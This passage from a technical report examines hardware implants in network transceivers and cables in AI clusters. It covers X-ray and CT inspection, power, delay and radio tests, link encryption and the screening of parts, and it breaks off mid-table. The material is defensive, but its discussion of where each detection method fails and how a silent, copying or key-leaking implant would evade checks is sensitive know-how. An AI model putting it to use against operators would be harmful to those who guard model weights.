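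Full attestation would cover both the device and its firmware. Permanent startup code would calculate a fingerprint of the firmware before it starts. The module would sign that fingerprint together with the host's random message, and the operator would compare the fingerprint with a list from the manufacturer. The security commands in version 5.3 do not include this firmware check. OIF has reserved more command numbers for security and left an empty section called "Module Boot Record" for a future feature. Its announcement of version 5.4 mentions neither.

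Operators who want to use the certificate need support from both the module and the switch. They should ask the module's supplier to demonstrate the reply to command 0044h and to provide the certificate authority's public key. They should ask the switch's supplier whether its software runs the challenge and what happens when a module fails it. It is better for a separate server to create the challenge and check the answer, because an attacker who controls the switch could otherwise make it report that every module passed.

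### Updating the modules in a cluster

Updating 20,000 modules one after another, at an hour each, would take more than two years. Operators therefore need software that updates many at once, with the switches and network adapters passing the file to their own modules. That software is a valuable target because an attacker who controls it could send altered firmware across the cluster during a single maintenance period, and the modules' signature checks might be the only remaining defence.

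A few precautions reduce the risk. Operators can require two people to approve each firmware file, and the update software can refuse any file whose fingerprint differs from the one the manufacturer published. Operators can also try a new version on a small group of modules for some days before using it more widely. If switches send a record of every firmware command to a separate machine, an intruder on the switch can't erase it, and operators can use it to spot updates that nobody scheduled.

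Differences between vendors make this harder. CMIS gives them common commands, but a host generally can't tell from a firmware file which modules it fits or what it changes. In August 2025, OIF members approved a project to define a standard firmware package that includes information for the host. They also plan a guide for developers whose hosts update modules from several manufacturers. OIF's announcement describes the aim as consistent updates and does not mention signatures. The project could still improve security if the package includes a signature that the host can check, because a switch could then reject an altered file before sending it to any module.

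## Examining parts by X-ray, power, delay and radio emissions

Checking a module's firmware doesn't show whether the module contains an unauthorized chip. Examiners can look for added or substituted hardware by X-raying the part or opening it. They can also look for signs of a working implant, such as extra power use, extra delay or radio signals. On fast links, the extra power use and delay may be too small to distinguish from normal variation.

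### Lumafield's scan of an O.MG cable

On 4 December 2024, Jon Bruner of Lumafield, which makes industrial X-ray scanners, posted images of the inside of an O.MG cable. Lumafield had earlier published a scan of an expensive Apple cable. According to Tom's Hardware's *USB-C cable CT scan reveals sinister active electronics*, the electronics in Apple's plug had made many people wonder whether somebody could put malicious hardware in a plug.

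An ordinary X-ray image is flat, so parts that lie above one another overlap. Even so, the flat image of the O.MG plug showed the microcontroller and the antenna. Bruner wrote that high-end Thunderbolt plugs contain some chips, but no normal USB connector has an antenna like this one. An examiner could therefore have rejected the cable from the flat image alone.

The flat image did not show the second die in the O.MG microcontroller. A die is the bare piece of silicon inside a chip's package, and this package holds two, one above the other. Lumafield found the second die with computed tomography (CT), in which a scanner X-rays a part from many angles and software combines the views into a three-dimensional image that an examiner can view one thin layer at a time. TechSpot reports that the second die was still easy to overlook. Lumafield's staff had to adjust the display settings before they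 could make out a second set of bond wires, the fine metal wires that connect a die to its package.

The bond wires were a better clue than the die because silicon hardly blocks X-rays. Hardware engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang writes on his blog, bunnie studios, that an X-ray image can show the size of a die and the position of its bond wires, but very little about its transistors. The University of Florida's *X-ray Tomography Applications for Electronics* (2021) gives diameters of about 24 to 31 micrometres for the bond wires in two other chips, less than half the width of a typical human hair.

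The second die is probably less sinister than the headlines suggested. CyberInsider's *O.MG Cable scan is a wake up call for hardware security* describes it as a storage chip. Manufacturers often package a memory die with a microcontroller to save space, so MG may have bought a standard part. CyberInsider also reports that Lumafield thinks flat X-rays would struggle to reveal a design like this. That is true of the second die but not of the whole cable, since the antenna was in plain view.

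X-rays are less reliable for parts that are supposed to contain chips. If an attacker added a die to the package of a module's genuine microcontroller, a two-dimensional X-ray might show nothing unusual. Margin Research's *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022) repeats Huang's estimates that such an implant would cost in the low tens of thousands of dollars for a chip with bond wires, and in the middle hundreds of thousands for one in a wafer-level package, which is barely larger than the die and has no bond wires. An intelligence agency could afford either. Margin Research adds that the technology for making counterfeit chips is bringing the cost down.

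### Genuine plugs with odd contents

Apple's Thunderbolt 4 cable shows why an examiner can't judge a plug by how much electronics it contains. Lumafield's *USB-C head-to-head comparison* (2023) describes the $129 cable as having 24 separate pins on a ten-layer circuit board. Many of the connections between layers are invisible from the outside. One track on the board has a small wiggle that might look suspicious, but Apple's engineers put it there to match the length of the track's partner. The plug also contains active chips, according to Tom's Hardware. A technician who had only seen the inside of a cheap USB cable could easily mistake all this for an implant.

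Lumafield also found oddities in the cheap cables it scanned for comparison. A $3.89 cable from ATYFUER had 24 pins, but only 12 were connected. Lumafield guessed that the extra pins might hold the plug more firmly, or that the factory might use the same design for more expensive cables. The seller listed it as a charging cable, but it had the wires for USB 2.0 data, so an operator could not have relied on it to keep data off a port. A $5.59 cable from NiceTQ was advertised as carrying 10 gigabits per second, but it had no circuit board and only enough wires for 480 megabits per second.

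None of these cables was an implant. Sloppy manufacturing, shared designs and false advertising all produce parts that don't match their descriptions, and an examiner would not have time to treat every mismatch as an attack.

Without a reference sample, an examiner can reach a firm conclusion only if the part should contain almost nothing. A USB charging cable doesn't need an antenna, and a passive copper network cable or an ordinary RJ45 socket doesn't need a processor. A two-dimensional X-ray is usually enough to check these parts. An 800-gigabit transceiver is full of chips by design, so the examiner can describe its components but has no basis for saying that any of them doesn't belong.

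### Comparison with a reference sample

In *We X-Rayed A Suspicious FTDI USB Cable*, the security company Eclypsium compared flat X-rays of two USB adapter cables. One had failed when transferring firmware images, and the other was a new cable bought from a large distributor for about $20. Eclypsium lists nine features that only the new cable had, including copper filling on the board, a heat-conducting pad under the main chip, and a smaller, newer chip.

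The researchers were sure that the two cables differed, but they did not know why. They thought the old cable might be a counterfeit, come from a factory that had once made genuine ones, or contain an unrelated chip programmed to identify itself as an FTDI product. Without matching the silicon to a known supplier, they wrote, "we can really only speculate." The uncertainty is real, although Eclypsium sells supply-chain security products and so has an interest in making the problem look hard. An operator who finds a similar difference in a transceiver will need the manufacturer's records to explain it.

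Genuine network modules with the same part number can look different, so an operator may need a reference sample for every factory and hardware revision. The manufacturer's own scans would be the best reference. If those are not available, the operator can buy a few modules through a different distributor, which makes it less likely that the same attacker has altered both sets.

Examiners who have no trusted sample can compare images of the modules in a batch. If one module in 200 has an extra chip, it deserves attention. This would work well against an attacker who intercepted a few parts in transit, but it would fail if somebody had altered the whole batch at the factory, because the images would all match.

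A substituted die of the same size, with its wires in the same places, would look genuine in a CT scan. Huang's IRIS method can help detect such a substitution. In *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, Huang explains that silicon becomes transparent in near-infrared light, so a modified camera can confirm roughly how a chip is laid out, including how much memory and how many processor cores it has. The camera needs a clear view of the bare silicon, so an examiner would first have to open the module, and many chip packages would still block the view.

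Laboratories can see much more detail using X-ray methods that reconstruct a chip's internal wiring layer by layer. *The Naked Chip* (Levi and Aeppli, 2022) describes these methods and shows part of an Intel processor made with 22-nanometre technology. The methods rely on a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building, so they are no use for checking deliveries, though they could settle an argument about one suspicious chip.

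### Scan times

Lumafield's evidence and its figures for scanning speed both come from a company that profits when people buy scanners. Lumafield's *Introduction to Neptune* (2022) states that its basic laboratory machine can scan a light plastic part in minutes, while a thick steel one may need a whole night. A network module is somewhere between the two, because it is small but its metal shell and heat sink block far more of the beam than the plastic of a USB plug.

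*Introducing Neptune Performance and Triton Performance* (Lumafield, June 2026) announced a laboratory scanner 12 times as fast as the original. Metrology News published a comparison of 30-minute and 3-minute scans from the same machine and called their quality nearly equivalent. For factories, Lumafield claims complete CT scans in as little as 10 seconds per part. An earlier Metrology News report gave 5 seconds for a previous version.

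| Time per scan | Scans per machine in 24 hours |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 48 |
| 3 minutes | 480 |
| 10 seconds | 8,640 |

These totals leave out the time for loading the machine and studying the images. The shortest scans are the least likely to reveal a hidden die. The University of Florida took 1,200 X-ray views of each chip it scanned. In a 10-second scan, that would leave about 8 milliseconds per view, so a fast scanner probably takes fewer views or produces noisier ones. It would still show an extra chip on the board but might miss an extra set of bond wires. According to an article on X-ray inspection in the trade magazine Electronic Device Failure Analysis, conventional high-resolution machines take several hours or even days to find small defects in large packages or circuit boards.

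Flat X-rays are much quicker than CT scans. Lumafield's *Introducing Mars for 100% Production Inspection* (2026) describes a machine that X-rays parts on a conveyor belt at up to 760 millimetres per second, even through their packaging. One version also records some depth. Lumafield suggests sending any batch that the machine flags to a CT scanner. A data centre could in principle X-ray every part this way at its loading dock and CT-scan any that look unusual. However, Lumafield gives no results for transceivers, and modules packed on top of one another would be harder to inspect than single parts.

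Scanning takes the part out of service. X-rays can also disturb the charge that stores data in flash memory, so the operator should ask the manufacturer how large a dose is safe and test the part before returning it to service.

### Weighing and opening modules

Weighing is cheap and fast but reveals little. A chip like the FPGA in FlexSFP, the programmable transceiver that Tulumello and colleagues built, probably weighs half a gram or less. A module weighs tens of grams or more, most of it metal, so small differences in the casting of the shell could mask the weight of an extra chip. For cables, weighing is nearly useless, since a few extra centimetres of copper weigh more than any implant. Bastille, which sells equipment for detecting wireless devices, says comparing weight and feel is unreliable but sometimes catches crude implants. Weighing could also catch a careless substitution if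 the replacement has a different shell or heat sink.

Opening a module, known as a teardown, gives much better evidence. An examiner can photograph the board, read the markings on the chips and trace the connections between them. This can reveal an FPGA where the manufacturer's design calls for a DSP. It can also show whether a chip is connected to the data lines or only to the slow management wires, which greatly affects what it could do. Counterfeiters often print false markings, but a laboratory can dissolve the chip's package with acid and examine the die.

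It helps to scan a module before opening it, because the examiner can then match each shape in the X-ray image to a chip on the board. This makes the image a more useful reference for later scans of the same model, including scans of modules that stay closed.

Teardown usually leaves a part unusable. Some transceivers are held together by screws or clips and survive careful opening, but dust on the optics or a damaged radio seal may still make them unfit for service. Plugs on active cables generally don't survive. Finding that one module is genuine offers limited reassurance about the others, and how much depends on the number of modules the operator samples.

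To learn what program a module runs, the operator needs either a laboratory that can read its memory or attestation, which many modules don't offer. Weighing the module or looking inside it doesn't reveal the program.

### Extra power

Every working implant uses power, so an operator can look for parts that draw more than they should. This works best on parts that should draw almost no power, such as an ordinary charging cable with nothing connected to the far end. *The CuVoodoo USB Bug Detector* describes a small tester, designed by an engineer named Kévin, that runs on a coin cell. The user plugs in one end of a USB cable, and a light comes on if the cable draws more than 1.6 milliamps, about 5 thousandths of a watt.

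MG's own detector also measures power. A tester that checked only the data wires would miss a dormant O.MG cable. Hak5 claims in *Malicious Cable Detector by O.MG* that the device analyses a cable's behaviour 200,000 times per second. According to Bastille, the documentation makes clear that the detector is not a forensic tool. An alarm is a reason to X-ray the cable, but a cable that triggers no alarm may still contain an implant.

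Network modules are harder to check by power draw because they normally use power. Tulumello and colleagues found that FlexSFP drew 0.63 watts more than an ordinary module. An increase of that size would be obvious in some parts of an AI cluster and easy to miss in others.

| Part | Usual or rated power | An extra 0.63 W as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Plug of a passive copper cable | Up to 0.1 W | More than 600% |
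| Ordinary 10-gigabit SFP | 0.89 W, measured | 70% |
| 1.6-terabit copper cable with linear amplifiers | 4.3 W at the switch end | 15% |
| 800-gigabit optical module | About 15 W | 4% |
| 1.6-terabit copper cable with DSPs | Up to 27 W | 2% |

Except for the SFP, these are ratings, usually the maximum the part may draw. Detection depends on how much genuine modules of the same model differ in power draw. Lasers vary from unit to unit and need more current as they age, and a chip draws more power when it is hot. Manufacturers publish the maximum for a model but rarely the variation between modules, so an operator would have to measure that on many modules.

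Variation in power draw among genuine modules makes implants harder to detect. As a rough example, suppose genuine 800-gigabit modules draw 15 watts on average, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3%, or 0.45 watts. An alarm set 0.63 watts above the average would go off for about 8% of genuine modules and miss about half of altered modules that drew an extra 0.63 watts. A higher limit would reduce false alarms but miss more implants.

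The operator can reduce the effect of variation between modules by recording each module's power draw on arrival and comparing it with later measurements under the same load and temperature. A sudden rise could mean that someone has swapped the module. But if someone altered the module before delivery, the first measurement already includes the implant's power draw.

Power measurements are more useful for finding implants that process a lot of traffic than small ones that are only occasionally active. A device that inspects all the traffic on an 800-gigabit link might need about 10 extra watts, which would stand out in almost any comparison. A device that sleeps most of the time may add only a few thousandths of a watt during a short test.

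A switch usually relies on a module's own reports of its power draw, which altered firmware can falsify. Operators therefore need a current sensor in the host or a separate test fixture. Tulumello and colleagues measured FlexSFP from outside, so the module had no influence on the result. Sensors on individual ports would allow checks without interrupting traffic, but many switches measure only the power supply as a whole, so a buyer should ask whether a switch has them. In a switch with 64 modules of 15 watts each, the modules alone draw almost a kilowatt, and nobody will notice another 0.63 watts in that total. A test fixture gives a cleaner result, but the technician has to unplug the module to use it.

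Power measurements can also sometimes reveal altered firmware. A processor's power use varies slightly with the instructions it runs, so laboratories can record the pattern and compare it with a genuine device's. This would be difficult in a fast module, because the microcontroller uses far less power than the DSP and lasers.

### Extra delay

An implant that checked a packet only once all of it had arrived, as most network adapters do, would delay each packet by at least the time it takes to receive it. For a 1,500-byte (12,000-bit) packet, the usual maximum on ordinary Ethernet, that is 1.2 microseconds at 10 gigabits per second, and less on faster links.

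| Link speed | Time to store 1,500 bytes | Length of fibre with the same delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Gb/s | 1,200 nanoseconds | 240 m |
| 100 Gb/s | 120 nanoseconds | 24 m |
| 400 Gb/s | 30 nanoseconds | 6 m |
| 800 Gb/s | 15 nanoseconds | 3 m |
| 1.6 Tb/s | 7.5 nanoseconds | 1.5 m |

The last column assumes light travels about 20 centimetres per nanosecond in glass. An extra 240 metres would be hard to explain in a data hall where the longest cable is 100 metres, but an extra 3 metres could just mean that a technician used a longer cable than planned. AI traffic often uses larger packets. Storing one of 4,096 bytes would take 41 nanoseconds at 800 gigabits per second, the same delay as about 8 metres of fibre.

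An implant can examine the address at the front of a packet and start sending the packet on while the rest is still arriving, so it doesn't have to store the whole packet. FlexSFP's chip performs one step every 6.4 nanoseconds, so a design with ten steps would add 64 nanoseconds, about a twentieth of the time needed to store a full packet on the same link. This is only an illustration, because Tulumello and colleagues did not report their module's delay and listed it as a question for further research. On the fastest links, an implant would first have to decode the error correction, which might take longer than storing the packet.

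Copying traffic adds even less delay, practically none if the original signal goes straight through while a second circuit receives the copy. A delay test can therefore find a device that changes or blocks packets as they pass, but may well miss one that only copies them.

Ordinary tools for measuring delay are too coarse to detect a difference of 15 nanoseconds. When an administrator sends a test message from one server to another, the software at each end adds several microseconds, an amount that varies from one message to the next, and queues in the switches add more. To detect such a small difference, an operator needs network adapters or test instruments that record arrival times in hardware, with errors of no more than a few nanoseconds. Many modern adapters can do this recording in hardware because some applications need closely synchronised clocks, but the precision varies between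 adapters.

The cleanest test is to leave the fibre in place and swap only the module. If the delay falls by 40 nanoseconds with a reference module and rises again with the original, the cable is not the source of the extra delay. The operator should repeat the test several times because the delay through some transceiver circuits changes slightly each time a link starts. The two modules should also be the same model and run the same firmware, because the DSP's settings affect the delay.

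A slow start, like that of Cisco's FPGA-based sensor modules, may also indicate an implant, although a firmware update could cause the same delay.

### Radio sweeps

Defenders can search for the signals of an implant that communicates by radio. In a radio sweep, a technician carries a receiver and an antenna through the building and records signal strength at each frequency. Most of the signals come from known transmitters, such as phones and the building's own Wi-Fi. The technician then follows any unexplained signal to where it is strongest. Fixed receivers can monitor for such signals continuously and estimate a transmitter's position by comparing the signal strength at each receiver.

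Radio sweeps work better against an O.MG cable that is using Wi-Fi than against a custom radio like the NSA's HOWLERMONKEY, partly because each Wi-Fi device sends an address with its messages. Common equipment can also detect mobile-phone connections. Data halls are hard to search because thousands of machines give off radio noise. Metal racks also block some signals and reflect others, so the strongest reading may be a rack or two from the source.

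A sweep can also miss an implant that isn't transmitting at the time. If an implant transmits for one minute a day at a random time, a two-hour sweep has only about an 8% chance of catching it. Continuous monitoring is much more likely to catch it, provided that the receivers cover the right frequencies and somebody investigates what they record. The O.MG cable can also wait for a particular wireless network before it acts, so it may stay quiet during a sweep if that network is absent.

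Technicians can test a single suspicious part in a shielded box, which blocks outside signals so that even a weak transmission stands out. They have to supply power and, for a transceiver, realistic traffic, since an implant may transmit only when it has data to send. X-rays complement this test because they can show an antenna even when the radio is off.

A radio sweep won't find an implant that has no radio. The PacketPortal probe sends the packets it copies over the same network as everyone else's traffic, and an implant in a transceiver could do the same. Defenders would have to look for those packets in traffic records instead. Altered firmware that only disrupts a link sends nothing extra. A sweep for RAGEMASTER, the NSA's monitor cable, would detect the operator's radar beam, but only while the beam was on.

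### The methods compared

| Method | What it can find | What it misses | Must the link be taken down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat X-ray | Antennas, extra chips, and processors in parts that should have none | Stacked dies, lookalike chips, altered firmware | Yes, once the part is installed |
| CT | Stacked dies, bond wires, hidden board layers, and differences from a reference sample | A substituted die with the same size and wiring, altered firmware | Yes |
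| Weighing | Crude substitutions with a different shell or heat sink | Most added chips, altered firmware | Yes |
| Teardown | Wrong chips and unexpected connections in the sampled part | Implants in parts left closed; altered firmware, unless a laboratory can read the memory | Yes, and the part is often lost |
| Power measured outside the module | Implants in passive parts, and busy implants in fast modules | Small or sleeping implants in fast modules, most altered firmware | Not with a sensor on each port; yes with a test fixture |
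| Readings supplied by the module | Faults and careless substitutions | Any implant or altered firmware that reports normal values | No |
| Delay | Devices that hold or change packets, mainly on slower links | Copying, most altered firmware, very short delays on fast links | Not with precise hardware timing; yes for a swap test |
| Radio sweep | Implants that transmit during the sweep | Implants that are silent or use the network, altered firmware | No for a room; yes for a shielded box |

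## Link encryption and what a compromised module can still do

If an operator encrypts traffic before it reaches a module, the module carries only ciphertext, which is unreadable without a secret key. An implant can still copy the data, but the copy is of little use. This protects equally well against an added chip, a substituted module and altered firmware, so the operator doesn't need to know which part is compromised. The protection depends on encrypting on the host's side of the module, but some new products encrypt inside the module.

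### Following one packet

Suppose a packet carries a piece of a model's weights from a storage server to a GPU server. It leaves through the storage server's network card, crosses two switches and arrives at the GPU server's network card. The path has three links, each with a module at both ends, so the packet passes through six modules.

The network cards can do the encryption. The storage server's card encrypts the packet's contents before they reach the first module, and the GPU server's card decrypts them, so the contents pass through all six modules and both switches as ciphertext. The destination address stays readable because the switches need it. IPsec, a long-established protocol for encrypting internet traffic, can work this way. Software on the servers can also encrypt the data before it reaches the card.

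MACsec encrypts each link separately. A switch encrypts the packet as it leaves through a port, and the next switch decrypts it on arrival, chooses the next port and encrypts it again with a different key. Modules between two MACsec ports carry ciphertext, but every switch briefly holds the plaintext. The operator also has to turn on MACsec in the servers' network cards, or the four modules on the server links will still carry plaintext.

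When the module does the encrypting, the switch sends it plaintext through the electrical contacts. The module's DSP encrypts each packet and sends it down the fibre. The module at the far end decrypts it for the next switch, so the encryption protects the data only while it is on the fibre.

| Where encryption happens | Where plaintext exists | Where the keys are | What an altered module could read |
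|---|---|---|---|
| Server software | The two servers | Server memory | Addresses, packet sizes and timing |
| Network card at each end | The servers and their cards | The two cards | Addresses, packet sizes and timing |
| Card and switch ports, with MACsec | The servers, cards and every switch on the way | Each card and switch | Addresses of the two neighbouring devices or of the local network, packet sizes and timing |
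| The module's DSP | All of these and the modules | The modules, and the hosts if they supply the keys | Everything |

An altered module that encrypts traffic could expose a link by leaking the encryption key. A 256-bit key is only 32 bytes, so it could be exported far faster than a terabyte of copied traffic. Anyone who obtained the key and tapped the fibre could read everything on it. If both modules on a link were altered, they could send plaintext while reporting that MACsec was on, and neither switch would receive any sign of it.

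Encrypting in the network cards means trusting the cards, which also run firmware. But a cluster has fewer cards than modules. In a full-capacity network with three layers of switches, each server port needs three links' worth of capacity, or six modules. Cards also tend to be better protected. NVIDIA's (2025) datasheet for its 800-gigabit card, the ConnectX-8, lists secure boot, encrypted firmware storage and attestation.

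### MACsec inside 1.6-terabit modules

In June 2026, OIF announced a white-paper project on MACsec in 1.6-terabit pluggable modules for hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. OIF's existing agreements for coherent modules at that speed don't cover encryption in the DSP, and without a common approach, modules from different makers might not work together. OIF says encryption is required on metro-facing links, which connect a data centre to others across a city.

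The obvious threat on such a link is someone tapping the fibre outside the operator's property. Encrypting in the module is a sensible defence against that, because the plaintext never leaves the building. It offers no protection against a compromised module, and OIF doesn't claim otherwise in its announcement.

The chip maker Marvell explains why the industry is moving MACsec into modules. On long-distance links, MACsec has usually been part of the main switch chip, where space is scarce and expensive. A separate encryption chip on the circuit board would probably need its own retimer, and replacing it could mean taking the switch offline. A coherent DSP can include MACsec without making the module larger, and technicians can replace modules easily. Marvell sells these DSPs, and according to Converge Digest it has announced two with built-in MACsec, one each for 800-gigabit and 1.6-terabit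 modules. Its arguments are about cost and convenience, so an operator worried about the modules may reasonably accept the extra cost of encrypting in the switch.

A proposal presented to IEEE 802 Nendica (2025), a discussion group within the body that writes the Ethernet standards, would also encrypt inside coherent modules, but would protect the whole bit stream instead of individual packets. That could hide packet sizes and timing from someone tapping the fibre, but the module would still receive everything in plaintext.

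Putting encryption in modules creates another problem, because a host that supplies the keys has to send them over the management bus. If the host doesn't check which module it is sending them to, a substitute would receive them too. In February 2026, OIF (2026) started a project called Security for CMIS, partly in response to demand for encryption in modules. It will define levels of security for the messages between host and module, including authentication and encryption. That should make it harder for a substitute to obtain keys, though not necessarily for a genuine module with altered firmware.

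### Encryption on AI networks

According to NVIDIA's datasheet, the ConnectX-8 has hardware for IPsec, MACsec and Google's newer PSP protocol. At the processor design conference Hot Chips (2025), the company advertised "line rate network encryption" for the card, meaning that encryption doesn't slow the link. Tech Edition's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin enters production for agentic AI factories* repeats a similar claim of end-to-end encryption at up to 800 gigabits per second. These are NVIDIA's claims, not independent measurements, but they make it hard to argue that fast Ethernet links can't be encrypted.

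Encryption is also harder in AI clusters because their servers mostly use RDMA, which lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving the main processor. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) notes that RDMA has no built-in encryption. Encrypting on the main processor would lose much of RDMA's speed advantage, so the card has to do it. Each card may also communicate with thousands of others. If each of 10,000 cards needed a separate key for every other card, each would store 9,999 keys, and the cluster would have about 50 million pairs to manage.

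MACsec avoids this because each port needs keys only for its neighbour, but the switches then handle plaintext. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* says MACsec and IPsec can both reach terabits per second but don't scale well enough for large AI networks.

Ultra Ethernet, a new standard for AI networks, tries to solve the problem of managing encryption keys. Its first specification (Ultra Ethernet Consortium, 2025) lets a group of network cards share one secret key and calculate others from it when needed. The cards encrypt traffic end to end, so the design doesn't require trust in the switches or anything else between the cards. However, because the key is shared, a single compromised card could expose the whole group's traffic in the simplest mode. Encryption is also optional, and the same network has to support protected and unprotected traffic side by side. Data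 may therefore be unencrypted even if a supplier says it supports Ultra Ethernet.

*Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) explains that each encrypted packet includes a 16-byte authentication tag, which reveals any change to the protected contents, and an 8-byte counter. Together they add about 0.6% to a 4,096-byte packet. The standard's designers limit each key to between 2<sup>27</sup> and 2<sup>34.5</sup> packets, depending on their assumptions about the attacker. A card sending 4,096-byte packets at 800 gigabits per second would reach that limit in 5 seconds to 17 minutes, so the standard includes a way to derive new keys automatically.

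Rambus, which licenses chip designs, offers Ultra Ethernet encryption circuits for speeds up to 1.6 terabits per second. It expects only network cards to need them, because switches forward the encrypted packets as usual. The standard is still changing, and the Ultra Ethernet Consortium published version 1.0.3 on 16 July 2026.

InfiniBand is weaker in this respect. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* describes keys that control which devices may communicate, change settings or access memory, but says that these keys "don't encrypt data". They help keep unauthorised machines out, but an implant in a module already sits between two authorised machines and can copy their packets, including any access keys in those packets.

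NVIDIA's article doesn't mention an option to encrypt packet contents. The ConnectX-8 supports both InfiniBand and Ethernet, but its manual lists MACsec among the Ethernet standards. Buyers should therefore ask whether the advertised encryption works in InfiniBand mode. They can also encrypt checkpoint files before storing them and decrypt them only in the GPU server. This protects the most complete copy of the weights on any kind of network, but it doesn't protect the data GPUs exchange with one another.

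Within a server or rack, NVIDIA's GPUs communicate over NVLink, which has its own encryption. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) measured how much this encryption slows communication between four B200 GPUs. It reduced the speed of direct transfers by 11 to 18%, depending on the method. In an all-reduce, an operation that combines results from every GPU and gives each the total, speed fell from 185 to 156 gigabytes per second, a 16% drop, although the paper reports 10%. Small writes took about four times as long, which particularly affects mixture-of-experts models because they send many small pieces of data to specialised parts of the model on different GPUs.

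The effect on a whole job depends on how long the GPUs spend waiting for data. If all-reduce takes up 10% of each training step, the measured slowdown would lengthen the step by about 2%. If it takes up 40%, the step would be about 7% longer. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* claims "up to 98%" of normal performance with its security features on, which is believable for jobs that communicate little.

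The newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends NVLink encryption to all 72 GPUs in a rack, according to StorageReview (2026). UALink, a rival standard for connecting AI processors, also has an encryption option. SemiWiki reports that it uses the same type of cipher as Ultra Ethernet. Traffic that leaves the rack through a network card needs separate protection.

It is much harder to establish whether operators use any of this. Tech Edition names eleven cloud providers that are adopting NVIDIA's confidential computing, which includes NVLink encryption. Adoption may mean only that customers can request the feature, and it doesn't show that a provider encrypts the links between racks. Customers would need to ask which links are encrypted, where the keys are kept and whether encryption is on by default.

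### Harms that remain

An altered module can still measure how much data passes and when. Training jobs exchange data in a regular rhythm and periodically write checkpoints, whose size could roughly indicate the size of the model. The Ultra Ethernet specification leaves such attacks out of scope. Operators could hide the pattern by sending dummy data, but that would use expensive network capacity.

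Ultra Ethernet can limit what one module receives by sending successive packets along different routes. Hoefler and colleagues describe an example network with 16 paths between distant machines, where a module on one path would receive about a sixteenth of a transfer. But spreading packets this way also lets one module disrupt more messages. There is a 99.8% chance that at least one packet of a 100-packet message will pass through that module, and if the module drops it, the receiver has to wait for another copy.

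Authenticated encryption stops a module from changing data unnoticed. If the module alters a packet, the receiver discards it, so an attempt to corrupt a model's training causes packet loss instead. These failures can also alert operators to tampering. Ordinary transmission errors usually fail Ethernet's checksum, and the receiver discards those packets before it checks the authentication tag. If a packet has a correct checksum but a wrong tag, either a rarer fault has occurred, such as a wrong key or a memory error in a switch, or somebody has changed the packet and recalculated the checksum. Operators should investigate repeated failures of this kind on one link.

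A module that can edit packets could also slow the network down by tampering with congestion marks. Switches add these marks to packets when their queues are filling up, and the senders respond by sending less. Ultra Ethernet doesn't authenticate the marks because switches have to be able to change them. According to the specification, tampering could obstruct delivery, and the receiving card couldn't detect it. MACsec helps because it encrypts the part of the packet that contains the marks. Semiconductor Engineering's *Securing Terabit Ethernet For AI* recommends using several protocols together, broadly because each protects against different things.

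No form of encryption prevents a module from turning off its laser or causing errors. Spare links can only reduce the damage.

Link encryption also doesn't protect the management bus, where a module could attack the host's software by sending malformed data. What the attacker gains depends on where the keys are. An attacker who takes over a switch that uses MACsec can read its traffic in plaintext, but if the network cards encrypt the traffic, the switch holds only ciphertext. Modules in the cards are more dangerous, because the card that reads a module's memory also holds the keys. Card makers should therefore isolate the code that reads modules from the encryption hardware.

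### Blocking a module's own traffic

A smart transceiver can create packets as well as copy them. If the ports at both ends of a link require MACsec, they will discard the packets it creates, because the module doesn't have the key. The operator has to configure the ports strictly, because some switches have a setting that lets plaintext through when the two ends fail to agree on a key, and a module could cause that failure by blocking the negotiation. Encryption between network cards helps less, because switches will normally still forward an unencrypted packet that a module inserts.

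Outbound controls are then the main defence. If a storage or GPU network still has a route to the internet, operators can usually remove it. Where machines need outside connections, operators can route that traffic through a few gateways that allow only approved destinations. The rules should cover IP addresses as well as domain names, unlike those of the forensic laboratory in MG's story.

A limit on total volume is less reliable, particularly for a cluster that serves users. If such a cluster sends 10,000 answers a second, each of 2 kilobytes, it sends about 1.7 terabytes a day. The tunnel that benjojo set up from a smart transceiver could add 110 gigabytes a day, or 6%, which could be mistaken for normal variation in traffic. A training cluster should send out much less, so the same tunnel would stand out.

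A module may also send packets from its host's address, in which case a firewall would attribute them to an approved server. Operators can look for this by comparing the number of packets the network card sent with the number the switch port received. Faults normally make the received count lower. If it is higher, after allowing for differences in how the two devices count, something on the link is adding packets. Both counts come from the hosts, so the module's firmware can't falsify them directly.

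Management networks need tighter rules because a stolen password there is more useful to an attacker than a large amount of data. Operators can restrict access to management controllers to a few well-protected administration servers. This helps contain an implant on one server's link, but a module between management switches could still impersonate a controller. Certificates prevent this only if the administrators' software checks them. Many controllers come with certificates that trigger browser warnings, and administrators who are used to dismissing these warnings would probably dismiss one caused by an impostor too.

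None of these rules affects a module with its own radio, because the data it sends by radio never passes through the firewall. A nearby attacker or a mobile-phone network can receive it directly. The radio can also receive commands, which the module could turn into packets on the protected side of the firewall.

If traffic is encrypted before it reaches such a module, the radio can send out only ciphertext and observations about volume and timing, and strict MACsec would reject any packets the attacker sent in. An unencrypted management link has neither protection. Operators who can't encrypt every link at once should probably start with the management network, where traffic is light and the links are slow enough to encrypt cheaply.

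## Screening tens of thousands of parts in an AI cluster

A laboratory can spend days on one suspicious module, so an operator with 50,000 modules has to choose which ones to examine, how closely and when. The choice depends on how many parts of each kind the cluster contains, how often technicians replace them, and how few altered parts an attacker would need.

### How many parts a cluster contains

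The number of parts depends mostly on how the network is laid out. Suppose a cluster has 1,024 GPUs in 128 servers, each GPU has its own 400-gigabit port, and all the servers can send at full speed at once. With 64-port switches, this takes a first layer of 32 switches that connect to the servers and a second layer of 16 that connect those switches to one another. Each GPU needs one link to the first layer and another link's worth of capacity between the layers, so the network has 2,048 links with 4,096 ends. A twin-port 800-gigabit transceiver module handles two ends, so the operator needs 2,048 modules, or two per GPU.

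If the servers are close enough to the first layer, 512 twin-port copper cables can replace half of those modules. The total number of plugs and modules to check stays the same, but plugs on passive cables are easier to check than the modules they replace.

The other networks are smaller. Two 400-gigabit ports per server for storage and users' traffic would add about 640 modules. The management network needs two cables per server, one for the management controller and one for the operating system, plus one for each switch and power distribution unit.

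| Part, for 1,024 GPUs | GPU network all optical | Copper from servers to first switches |
|---|---|---|
| Modules in the GPU network | 2,048 | 1,024 |
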